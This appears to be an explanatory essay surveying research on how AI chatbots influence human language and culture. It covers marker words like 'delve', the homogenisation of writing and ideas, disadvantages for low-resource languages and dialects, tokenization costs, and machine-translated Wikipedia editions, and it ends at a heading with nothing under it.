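The words associated with AI writing change quickly. For *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied all 14,262 papers they could obtain from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2026. "Delve" and its variants rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. The 2024 rise was almost as large in papers that never mentioned language models, so it did not come from authors quoting chatbots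 or writing about them.

### Marker words in speech

Papers can't show whether people's own language has changed, because a word in a paper may have come straight from a chatbot. Unscripted speech is a better test. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty words that AI overuses became about 23 per cent more common overall, while their synonyms rose by about 3 per cent, which could be chance. The comparison with synonyms helps to rule out a change of topic as the cause. But six of the twenty words, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common.

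Words also come into fashion without AI. To account for this, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, compared each word with a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mix to match the word's pattern of use before ChatGPT's release. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

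The current version of the study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that software had classified as unscripted. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than its stand-in in science and technology podcasts, with a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 63 per cent, and slightly less common than its stand-in in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise. An ordinary fashion could still have begun in the same months by coincidence, but it would have had to involve the words that ChatGPT favoured.

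They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random. Three minutes after the game, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

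This shows that a chatbot can change what people say next, but people copy the words of human partners to a similar degree, and three minutes is a short time. Contractor and Reyes tested students again after a week. When the students first wrote with AI, a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as machine-written than of the control group's. In their second essay, written without AI, that difference disappeared, although graders still rated their work somewhat higher. The students had apparently learned something about the topic without picking up the chatbot's style, or at least any part of it that the detector could recognise.

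People can also turn against a word. The press and social media made "delve" a well-known sign of AI, and by early 2026 it was 15 per cent less common in science and technology podcasts than its stand-in. Newer models also use it less. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*) that he now avoids em dashes in case readers think a machine wrote his work. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have attracted less attention and remain more common in speech than before.

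### Has written English become less varied?

A few dozen words can spread without making a language less varied, so testing the third claim requires measuring variety directly. Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of writing complexity in Reddit stories, local American news and computer science abstracts. The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, even as average complexity rose, much as in the example of the three writers.

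These data come from real writing, but they can't isolate the cause as well as the rewriting test can. In the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT's release and fell more than twice as fast afterward. Changes in AI use helped to predict later changes in variance, with a lag of up to five months. They did on Reddit too, with lags of up to 20 months, but I wouldn't put much weight on that test because it fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data. In local news, variance dropped sharply around the release, before most reporters could have made a habit of using ChatGPT, and AI use did not predict later changes in variance.

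In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared about 33,000 news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, from 20 English-speaking countries, and found no narrowing of vocabulary. Two measures of vocabulary range hardly changed, and the third, MTLD, rose from 214 to 255. Words typical of AI rose from 0.23 to 0.35 per cent of the text.

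This result is compatible with the one from local news because Fitterer and colleagues measured variety within articles, which can stay the same or rise while the articles grow more alike. They suspect that their measures are unsuited to detecting a loss of variety across a very large collection of texts.

Kosch and colleagues measured both the variety of vocabulary within CHI papers and the similarity between papers. Vocabulary became more varied, with MTLD up 19 per cent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. To measure similarity, they repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one. The share was between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. The increase was small, and it began three years before the first CHI papers whose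 authors could have used ChatGPT. If AI were steadily making these papers more alike, the share should have been highest in 2026.

The influence extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared news articles with a language model's continuations of them and found that the model overused verbs meaning roughly "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages. In ten languages with longer records, words AI favours became more common in the news after 2022, though the increase was smaller than in scientific English.

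### When writers and models learn from each other

Companies train new models partly on recent text, which increasingly includes text that older models helped to write. Sourati and colleagues expect this loop to keep reducing variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen modelled the loop in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) and got a more complicated result.

In their model, a style is a set of frequencies, such as how often a writer uses a certain word or construction. Each writer has a preferred style and gradually moves towards a compromise between that and the AI's style:

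final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style

The number λ (lambda) measures conformity. At 0 the writer ignores the AI, and at 1 the writer copies it completely. Suppose 20 per cent of one writer's sentences are long, compared with 60 per cent of another's and 50 per cent of the AI's, and λ is 0.5 for both writers. The model then gives these results:

| Type of AI | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
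|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| One shared model that never changes | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| One shared model, retrained on both writers' text | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| A personal model for each writer | 25% | 55% | 30 points |

Retraining moves the shared model to the writers' average of 40 per cent, but the gap between the writers is the same as with a fixed model. Personal models preserve more of the gap. In the table, two thirds of the new text for each personal model comes from its own writer and one third from the average of both writers. If all of it came from its own writer, the whole gap would remain.

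The loop alone therefore doesn't make variety keep shrinking, at least when everyone conforms equally. In simulations where some writers conformed more than others, retraining a shared AI model reduced variety further. The analysis also assumes that retraining reproduces the average style accurately. If each new AI system also dropped some rarer phrasing, as the "explore" example suggests it might, variety could fall with every generation.

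Thejaswi and colleagues then let the writers in their model choose how much to conform. A standard style is easier to read and may please reviewers, but each writer who adopts it also makes everyone else's writing less distinctive. Suppose writers care three times as much about matching the standard as about either keeping their own style or differing from others. Each moves two thirds of the way to the AI's style, although the group would be best off if they all moved halfway. Moving halfway would give the group 2.25 times as much variety, as the model measures it. These numbers are illustrative, because Thejaswi and colleagues did not use real writing to estimate how much people conform.

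### Writers working in a second language

Many scientists use AI partly to sound more like everyone else. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 AI helped with 72 per cent of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and with 37 per cent of those from English-speaking countries. The figure was highest in South Korea, at 85 per cent, and lowest in the United Kingdom, at 28 per cent. Before 2023 the marker words were much rarer in papers from non-English-speaking countries, but by 2025 they were about equally common in both groups.

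Some of this convergence began before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) trained software to tell from the English abstract of a research paper which of eight languages or varieties of English its author grew up with. The software was right 73 per cent of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63 per cent for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came in 2016–2022, before chatbots, when good machine translation became widely available. With only 50 papers per group in each period, the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. But when current models rewrote the abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had between the earliest and latest papers, so heavier use of AI could remove many of the remaining traces of authors' language backgrounds.

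I think this is mostly a good trade in scientific abstracts. Reviewers can judge a Korean biologist's work more fairly when the English no longer distracts them, and readers lose little if word order and the use of "a" and "the" no longer reveal the author's first language. The case is weaker for writers who never faced that barrier. British authors also became harder to recognise, and the software mostly misclassified them as American.

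The benefit is also uncertain. Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or careless use of AI. That would most hurt people who rely on AI to write in English, because they may find it hardest to tell which words now make readers suspect AI use.

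## What AI does to small languages and dialects

AI may be making people's English more alike, but a community that gives up its own language for English loses much more than some variety of style. Linguistic diversity has three parts:

- the number of living languages
- how evenly speakers are spread among them
- the variety within each language, including its dialects

Two countries can have the same number of languages but differ in how likely people are to share a first language. If a country has four languages and a quarter of the people speak each, two people picked at random have different first languages 75 per cent of the time. If 97 per cent speak one language and 1 per cent speak each of the other three, the figure is 6 per cent. A language counts as living while it still has native speakers, so the total number of languages is slow to reflect a decline in speakers.

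The 29th edition of the language catalogue Ethnologue lists 7,170 living languages. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026), which uses a slightly different Ethnologue total of 7,159, reports that 44 per cent are endangered, 49 per cent are stable and 7 per cent are institutional, meaning that governments, schools and the media use them. A language becomes endangered when its speakers start teaching their children a more dominant one instead. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* notes that linguists have worried about this for several decades. The decline therefore began long before chatbots, and the 44 per cent figure is not a measure of AI's effect.

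### Languages with hardly any text

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training AI. Researchers use the term loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found it used for 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion.

One index scores 8,168 languages, including some extinct ones, from 0 to 100 based on how many text collections, AI models, benchmarks, translated texts, grammars and dictionaries cover each language. Almost three quarters of the languages scored below 10, and 3,609 had none of these resources. One of the web collections covers 1,871 languages, but only 210 languages appear in any of the nine benchmarks. Developers can therefore say that a model covers a language even when none of those benchmarks can test how well it works in that language. The index also gives credit for a language's presence in a collection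 however bad the text is, so the real position is probably worse than the scores suggest.

The number of speakers does not predict a language's score well. Basque and Welsh score well for their size because institutions and speakers have worked on language technology. Malay scores only 24, largely because developers label much of the relevant text as Indonesian.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) says that about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers are almost absent online. This overstates how many speakers the languages have, because the category includes any language with above-median vitality and below-median digital presence. Vitality is a score based on a language's number of speakers and how securely it passes between generations. The typical language has only thousands of speakers, so a language can score above the median with far fewer than a million.

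### How poor AI could push a language into decline

The fear is that AI will set off a spiral:

1. A model has little text in a language to learn from, so it works badly in that language.
2. Speakers get better results in a larger language and start using that one with AI.
3. They write less in their own language.
4. The next models have even less new text to learn from, relative to larger languages.

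There is good evidence for the first step. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a study by employees of the language-services company RWS, tested 53 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.88 for German, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and the correlation with the logarithm of that share was 0.86.

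*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the grammar of different languages and found a similar pattern. All three were more accurate about languages with a larger digital presence.

The later steps are inference. Khanna and Li expect a language's absence online to speed up its decline offline, but they compare languages at a single time, so their data can't show that one causes the other. Many speakers of small languages wrote mainly in a larger one before they had AI. The kind of shift that linguists have observed is parents bringing up children in a larger language such as Spanish, which is very different from asking a chatbot for help in it. To find out whether AI contributes to that shift, researchers would have to follow families over several years and compare languages that AI handles well with similar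 languages that it doesn't.

### Are the gaps closing?

AI translation is catching up for low-resource languages, at least for those that appear in benchmarks. Burkert and colleagues tested models dating from 2024 to June 2026. From the earliest models to the latest, the average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. High-resource languages had little room left to improve, but the best recent models reached about 0.74 on low-resource ones, a large gain in two years.

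How well AI works in a small language depends heavily on which model people use. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated texts through several languages in turn and then back into the original, so that errors could build up. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 out of 100 on low-resource African and South American sequences, compared with 91.0 on high-resource ones. The next-best model scored only 43.7 on the low-resource sequences. A speaker who tried only the second model could reasonably conclude that AI was useless in their language.

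Neither benchmark shows what happens to the smallest languages. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled spelling and a recognised written standard, and left out Kurdish, which has two standards and two scripts. Fijian and Quechua are much better documented than most languages with nothing in the ABAQUS index.

Preserving the meaning of a sentence is also easier than writing it correctly. Burkert and colleagues gave the models sentences that tested difficult points of each language's grammar. Half of the sentences contained a mistake, and on average the models caught only 44 per cent of these. Linguists had picked the sentences to fool AI, and the models retested on more ordinary errors did far better.

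### Paying more for the same sentence

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To build a list of tokens, developers usually run a program that starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a collection of text. If most of the text is English, common English words end up as one token each, while words in rarer languages stay split into several tokens. Companies usually charge by the token, so the same content costs more in those languages.

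Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short pieces of programming help and counted the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-4o would use. The table applies their ratios to a text that takes 100,000 tokens in English. The last row shows how much content fits into the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once.

| | English | Bengali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
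| Tokens for the same content | 100,000 | 156,000 | 237,000 |
| Cost at $2.50 per million tokens | $0.25 | $0.39 | $0.59 |
| Content that fits in the window, in English tokens | 128,000 | 82,000 | 54,000 |

Yoruba does worse than Bengali although it uses the Latin alphabet, probably in part because its tone marks and the dots under its letters break words into more pieces. The Yoruba figure is rougher, because a machine made the translations and the researchers checked them only for obvious faults. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used the same tokenizer on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found an even larger ratio for Yoruba, which needed 3.1 times as many tokens as English, while Amharic needed 6.8 times as many. Câmara runs a company that develops language models and sells its own approach to this problem, but anyone can repeat the count.

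Newer tokenizers have helped some languages much more than others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared 997 sentences across OpenAI's models. Hindi needed 7.5 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but only 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o. For Shan, a language of Myanmar, the ratio fell from 19 to 8. Regional languages in rich countries also need extra tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) found that, with 2026 tokenizers, Breton needs roughly 45 per cent more tokens than French, and Tahitian 130 per cent more.

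For most people these costs probably matter less than bad answers. In the table, the extra charge for Yoruba is 34 cents on a text about as long as a novel. Token counts matter more to a school or a small company that runs a free model on its own cheap computers. Roy and colleagues tested two such models, which needed about 4.5 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English. The extra tokens make the models slower and use more memory.

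### Wikipedia pages that nobody corrected

AI can also damage the text that a small language already has. Wikipedia has editions in over 340 languages, and for some of them it is one of the few large sources of text online. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers who work on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

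A thousand bad articles would hardly change the English Wikipedia, which has millions, but they would make up half of an edition with only a thousand good ones. MIT Technology Review warns that AI systems then learn from these pages, so the mistakes in them can reappear in later translations.

Machine-translated text has entered training data. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of web pages. Only 42 per cent of its roughly 144,000 pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 30 per cent were machine translations, and 22 per cent were in Hebrew, which software had mistaken for Yiddish because the two share an alphabet. The collection predates ChatGPT, so older programs must have produced the translations, but chatbots have since made it easier for the problem to spread.

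It is less clear how much this harms the models. The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that small languages will suffer first from model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the less common parts of the data. Its experiments are preliminary, and in one, the languages that changed most were Swedish and Polish, which have millions of speakers and plenty of text.

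Wikipedia's editors have restricted a group of paid contributors whose AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. Since October 2026, every language edition has also shown a warning when someone pastes in text that carries hidden traces of a chatbot. Small editions still need people who know the language well enough to fix the errors that get through.

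### How models treat dialects

Language models often interpret a non-standard dialect correctly but still describe its speakers more negatively. The best-known evidence concerns African American English. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in this dialect and in standard English and compared what the models associated with the writers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt mentioned race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training seems to have suppressed negative statements about the group when it is named, but left the negative association with the dialect in place.

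*Dialect vs Demographics* describes how several stages of training can put a dialect at a disadvantage. Filters that clean up training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, leaving between 7 and 180 documents in the dialect per 100,000 in major collections. Many developers then use automatic scorers, called reward models, in reinforcement learning. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that these scorers were about 4 per cent less accurate on texts in the dialect, often scored standard English higher, and steered conversations towards it. A model trained with such a scorer would learn to answer in standard English even when the user writes in dialect.

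Later models still have the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found it in both downloadable and private models, and it grew when a model received texts in the two dialects together. An employer who asked AI to compare two applicants' messages could create that situation. The experiments measured which stereotypes the models attached to texts, but did not follow real decisions about jobs or loans.

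Biased AI alone seems unlikely to end African American English, which has survived generations of similar prejudice from schools and employers. The more immediate harm is to the speakers whom models judge unfairly.

Small languages can also lose some of their character when AI writes them. Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose models often produce Yiddish that is too close to German. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2023, that grammatical structures from larger languages "bleed into" translations in smaller ones. If learners picked up Yiddish from such a model, the language could lose some of its variety even if it kept its speakers.

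### Could AI help small languages survive?

People often give up a language because a larger one leads to better schools, jobs and information. Cheap, accurate translation could weaken that pressure. Parents who speak Quechua could raise their children in it and still read a contract or a medical leaflet written in Spanish. Like the spiral, this argument is an inference, because it predicts what families will do. For now, it is weakest for the languages under the most pressure, because they have the least text and translation works worst in them. Good translation might also remove a reason for newcomers to learn the local language.

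There is better evidence that a modest effort can make AI work in a small language. Maltese scores about 0.74 in M-GATE despite having one of the smallest shares of web text. Burkert and colleagues attribute this score to carefully prepared translations and the language's official EU status. *BYOL* (2026) gave small models extra training in two low-resource languages, and the models outperformed a general model about seven times their size. For languages with almost no text, the paper proposes translating a user's question into a larger language and the answer back.

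Katz and colleagues did something similar for Yiddish, which has around a million speakers. They collected 915 million words, most of them from about 12,000 scanned books, and used them to train an existing model further. The training took 207 hours on a single chip. The resulting model beat other open models of similar size across their Yiddish tests. Because they improved both the amount and the quality of the Yiddish text, it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding bad translations.

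Speech tools may help languages that people speak more than they write. In 2018 the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked people in New Zealand to read phrases aloud and gathered more than 300 hours of recordings in about ten days. It used them to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and reports that the software transcribes with 92 per cent accuracy. Communities can use software like this to make decades of recorded speech searchable, or to help learners with pronunciation.

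UNRIC's *Mother Language Day* (2026) welcomes digital tools that connect learners of northern Europe's Sámi languages across long distances, but stresses that young people also need teachers, classes and safe places to speak. It adds that using a minority language online can attract hate.

Communities also disagree with outsiders about who should own the data. *Translation and data ethics* quotes a complaint that Western writers "uncritically" treat technology for low-resource languages as a social good. Te Hiku keeps control of its recordings under a licence that requires any benefit from them to return to Māori. Control of the data is more mixed in the Yiddish project, which university researchers led. The Yiddish Book Center provided the scanned books under a research agreement, while the posts from two Yiddish forums came from public pages, with the usernames removed.

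## Whether AI makes cultures and ideas more alike

A community can keep its language and still lose some of what made its writing distinctive, such as how directly people ask for a favour or which details of a festival they mention. Cultural homogenisation means that differences like these shrink, either between cultures or among the people within one. Cultural bias is a separate problem, in which a model's answers fit some cultures better than others.

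In this made-up example, 60 per cent of work emails in country A contain an apology, compared with 20 per cent in country B. In the last two rows, everyone moves halfway towards the AI's style.

| AI | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Writes like country B, but nobody copies its style | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Writes like country B | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
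| Writes halfway between the two | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

How much the two countries converge depends on how far people follow the AI, while the model's bias affects who has to change. Even a model that favours neither country can halve the gap between them if people imitate it, whereas a biased model that nobody imitates leaves the gap unchanged.

### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. In each country, a randomly chosen group got suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first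 suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

With AI, Indian writers took 35 per cent less time and Americans 30 per cent less, a difference that could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indian writers benefited less from each suggestion. Indian writers accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19 per cent, and Indian writers also had to edit them in slightly more of the tasks. However, the study measured benefit by dividing a writer's total speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Someone who accepts six suggestions therefore scores a third lower than someone who accepts four and writes equally fast, regardless of how fast either would have written without AI.

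The evidence that the writing converged is better. Agarwal and colleagues used software to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar content. They then compared pairs of embeddings using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing, but the first shift was nearly twice as large.

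A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 91 per cent of the time when people wrote without AI and 84 per cent of the time when they wrote with it. For the emails, which had no food or festivals to reveal the country, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 per cent. When writing about Diwali, one Indian writer without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another, using AI, wrote mainly about lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

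Whether AI changed people's choice of topic is less clear. Three essays by Indians writing with AI named sushi, compared with none by those writing without it, but the share about Christmas rose only from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent. The groups were also small, with just 24 Indians writing without AI. The test of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 overstates how certain the result is, because it treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although the same few dozen people wrote them.

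GPT-4o's suggestions leaned Western, so this experiment can't separate the effect of that bias from the effect of people sharing a model. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* by choosing the AI's style themselves. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American workers email a boss in their own language, first without AI, then with a direct AI draft and with an indirect, apologetic one. The table shows how the number of apologies, polite requests and similar expressions per 100 words changed from the email written without AI.

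| AI draft | Japanese writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.7 | −0.5 |
| Indirect | +0.2 | +4.9 |

Each group changed most when the draft followed the other culture's norms. An AI that followed Japanese norms would make American emails more Japanese, so convergence doesn't require a Western bias.

These shifts are about what you would expect, because people mostly sent the draft they received. On average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The effect on everyday email is probably smaller, because Sakai and colleagues picked the drafts that differed most in style and left out people who did not ask for a draft both times, including more than a third of the Americans.

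### Whose values do models express?

Researchers often test models for cultural bias with questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. They use the answers to ten of the questions to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values.

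Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place 12 models on this map among 88 countries. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten fell in the self-expression half, in line with earlier findings that models resemble Western, English-speaking countries. Four of the ten were Chinese, so a model's country of origin poorly predicts the values it expresses.

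The exact positions are much less reliable. For 42 per cent of the combinations of model and question, rewording and chance changed the answer by more than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to 101 questions with those of people in 13 countries. They used seven languages and mostly newer models, and measured distance on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance). When they asked in English without naming a country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer each model came to people's answers when asked in other ways. A negative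 number means that the model moved further away.

| Way of asking | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Naming the user's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Asking the model to play someone from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Asking it to predict that person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

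The distance could not fall to zero, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. If 60 per cent of people say yes and 40 per cent say no, the best single answer is still 0.4 away. Even so, three of the four models came much closer when they were asked to predict people's answers than when they were told only the user's country, so they contain more information about other countries' values than their ordinary answers show.

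All these comparisons measure bias. They don't show whether people who use a model come to share its values.

### Better stories, but more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making people's work more alike. If it suggests the same good plot to every writer, each story may get better, but there will be less variety in their plots.

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether AI makes short stories more alike. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), AI made individual stories more creative but the set less varied. Writers who saw one AI idea wrote stories 0.56 standard deviations more similar to one another than unaided stories were. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted story was more similar to the rest of its group than about 71 per cent of unaided stories were to theirs. Similar experiments with co-writing and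 brainstorming also found a loss of variety.

This finding has held up fairly well. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, repeated the analysis of the 293 stories with three other embedding models and got effects of 0.29 to 0.50. The AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 per cent longer, and length can affect similarity scores. When they allowed for length in one of the three models, the effect was 0.21 and only borderline significant.

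*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined six results on people working with AI and found a large average loss of variety in their ideas, of 0.86 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.40 to 1.33). *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared sets of product ideas that came entirely from AI with sets from people, and the AI sets were less varied in all 32 comparisons.

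The evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests on the data science site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike, and more entrants used 42 as the starting number for their random processes, an old programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. But Burtch found no evidence that entrants' approaches to the problems had converged.

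Some apparent convergence online comes from the way researchers measure it. On two technical question-and-answer sites, Liu and Shu found that the similarity between answers seemed to jump by 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. But answers had become longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, and the embedding model used to measure similarity gave longer texts higher scores. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, the jump was even larger. After they corrected for length, neither these sites nor two political forums on Reddit showed any convergence that began with ChatGPT. On the forums, left-wing and right-wing users had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, then stopped converging.

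### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubt that using several models would preserve much variety, because different models give similar answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was still 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though both belonged to the Qwen family.

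A similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and usually a tone. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and the typical similarity of those is only about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs were above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8. This still leaves some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

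Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of them compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since ancient Greece, so they might well choose it often too. Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

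### From a model's habits to a whole culture

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) is an opinion paper that combines findings like these into an account of how AI could make a culture less varied. Some steps in that account have much better support than others.

| Link in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
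| Training favours common patterns and dominant viewpoints | good |
| Models' answers vary less than people's | good for some tasks, but often without matched human answers |
| People accept much of what models offer | good, from experiments |
| Users' writing and opinions become more alike | mostly from short experiments |
| Users begin to reason in the same way | mostly conjecture |
| New models learn from this text and narrow culture further | computer models and tests on AI, not whole societies |
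| People who don't use AI conform too, and groups solve problems less well | conjecture |

The review cites evidence that AI can change opinions as well as wording. In one experiment, people wrote about social media with a model that researchers had set up to favour or oppose it. The writers' own opinions, measured afterwards, moved towards the model's position. This shows that influence is possible, but most models aren't deliberately set up to favour one side.

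Much of the evidence on reasoning concerns the models, not their users. The review describes a test in which step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn categories that had exceptions. People who use GPT-4o won't necessarily start to overlook exceptions.

In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports that Sourati also expects people who never use AI to feel pressure to write and think like those who do. This is plausible, since people adapt to those around them, but people could also try to write differently from AI, and some already avoid words and punctuation that readers associate with it. The review acknowledges that there is a lack of studies that follow people over time, and that some standardisation makes it easier to communicate and work together.

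### Short experiments and older technologies

Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues spent only about three to five minutes on each text. Someone earning $2 for writing about food on a website has less reason to reject a suggestion than someone writing to a friend. Over several months, the effect might weaken as people tire of a model's style or learn to steer it, or strengthen as they get used to accepting whatever it offers. Experiments this short can't show which is more likely.

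Earlier technologies also made cultures more alike. Printing helped spread standard forms of national languages, and broadcasting brought the same programmes and accents into millions of homes. But printing also made newspapers possible and helped the novel flourish, and broadcasting gave rise to radio drama and the soap opera. AI could likewise let people with good ideas but little technical skill make films, games or music they couldn't have made before. A study that measured only the loss of existing differences would leave out anything new that AI made possible.

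Sourati and colleagues reply that books and schools give people ideas that they must absorb and adapt for themselves, while a language model can supply the finished argument. Hundreds of millions of people also rely on the same few models. These differences weaken the comparison with printing, but they don't show that the losses will outweigh the gains. Radio drama appeared within a few years of regular broadcasting, but the newspaper came more than a century after printing, so it may be too early to judge AI by the new forms it has produced.

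### Can prompts or personal models restore variety?

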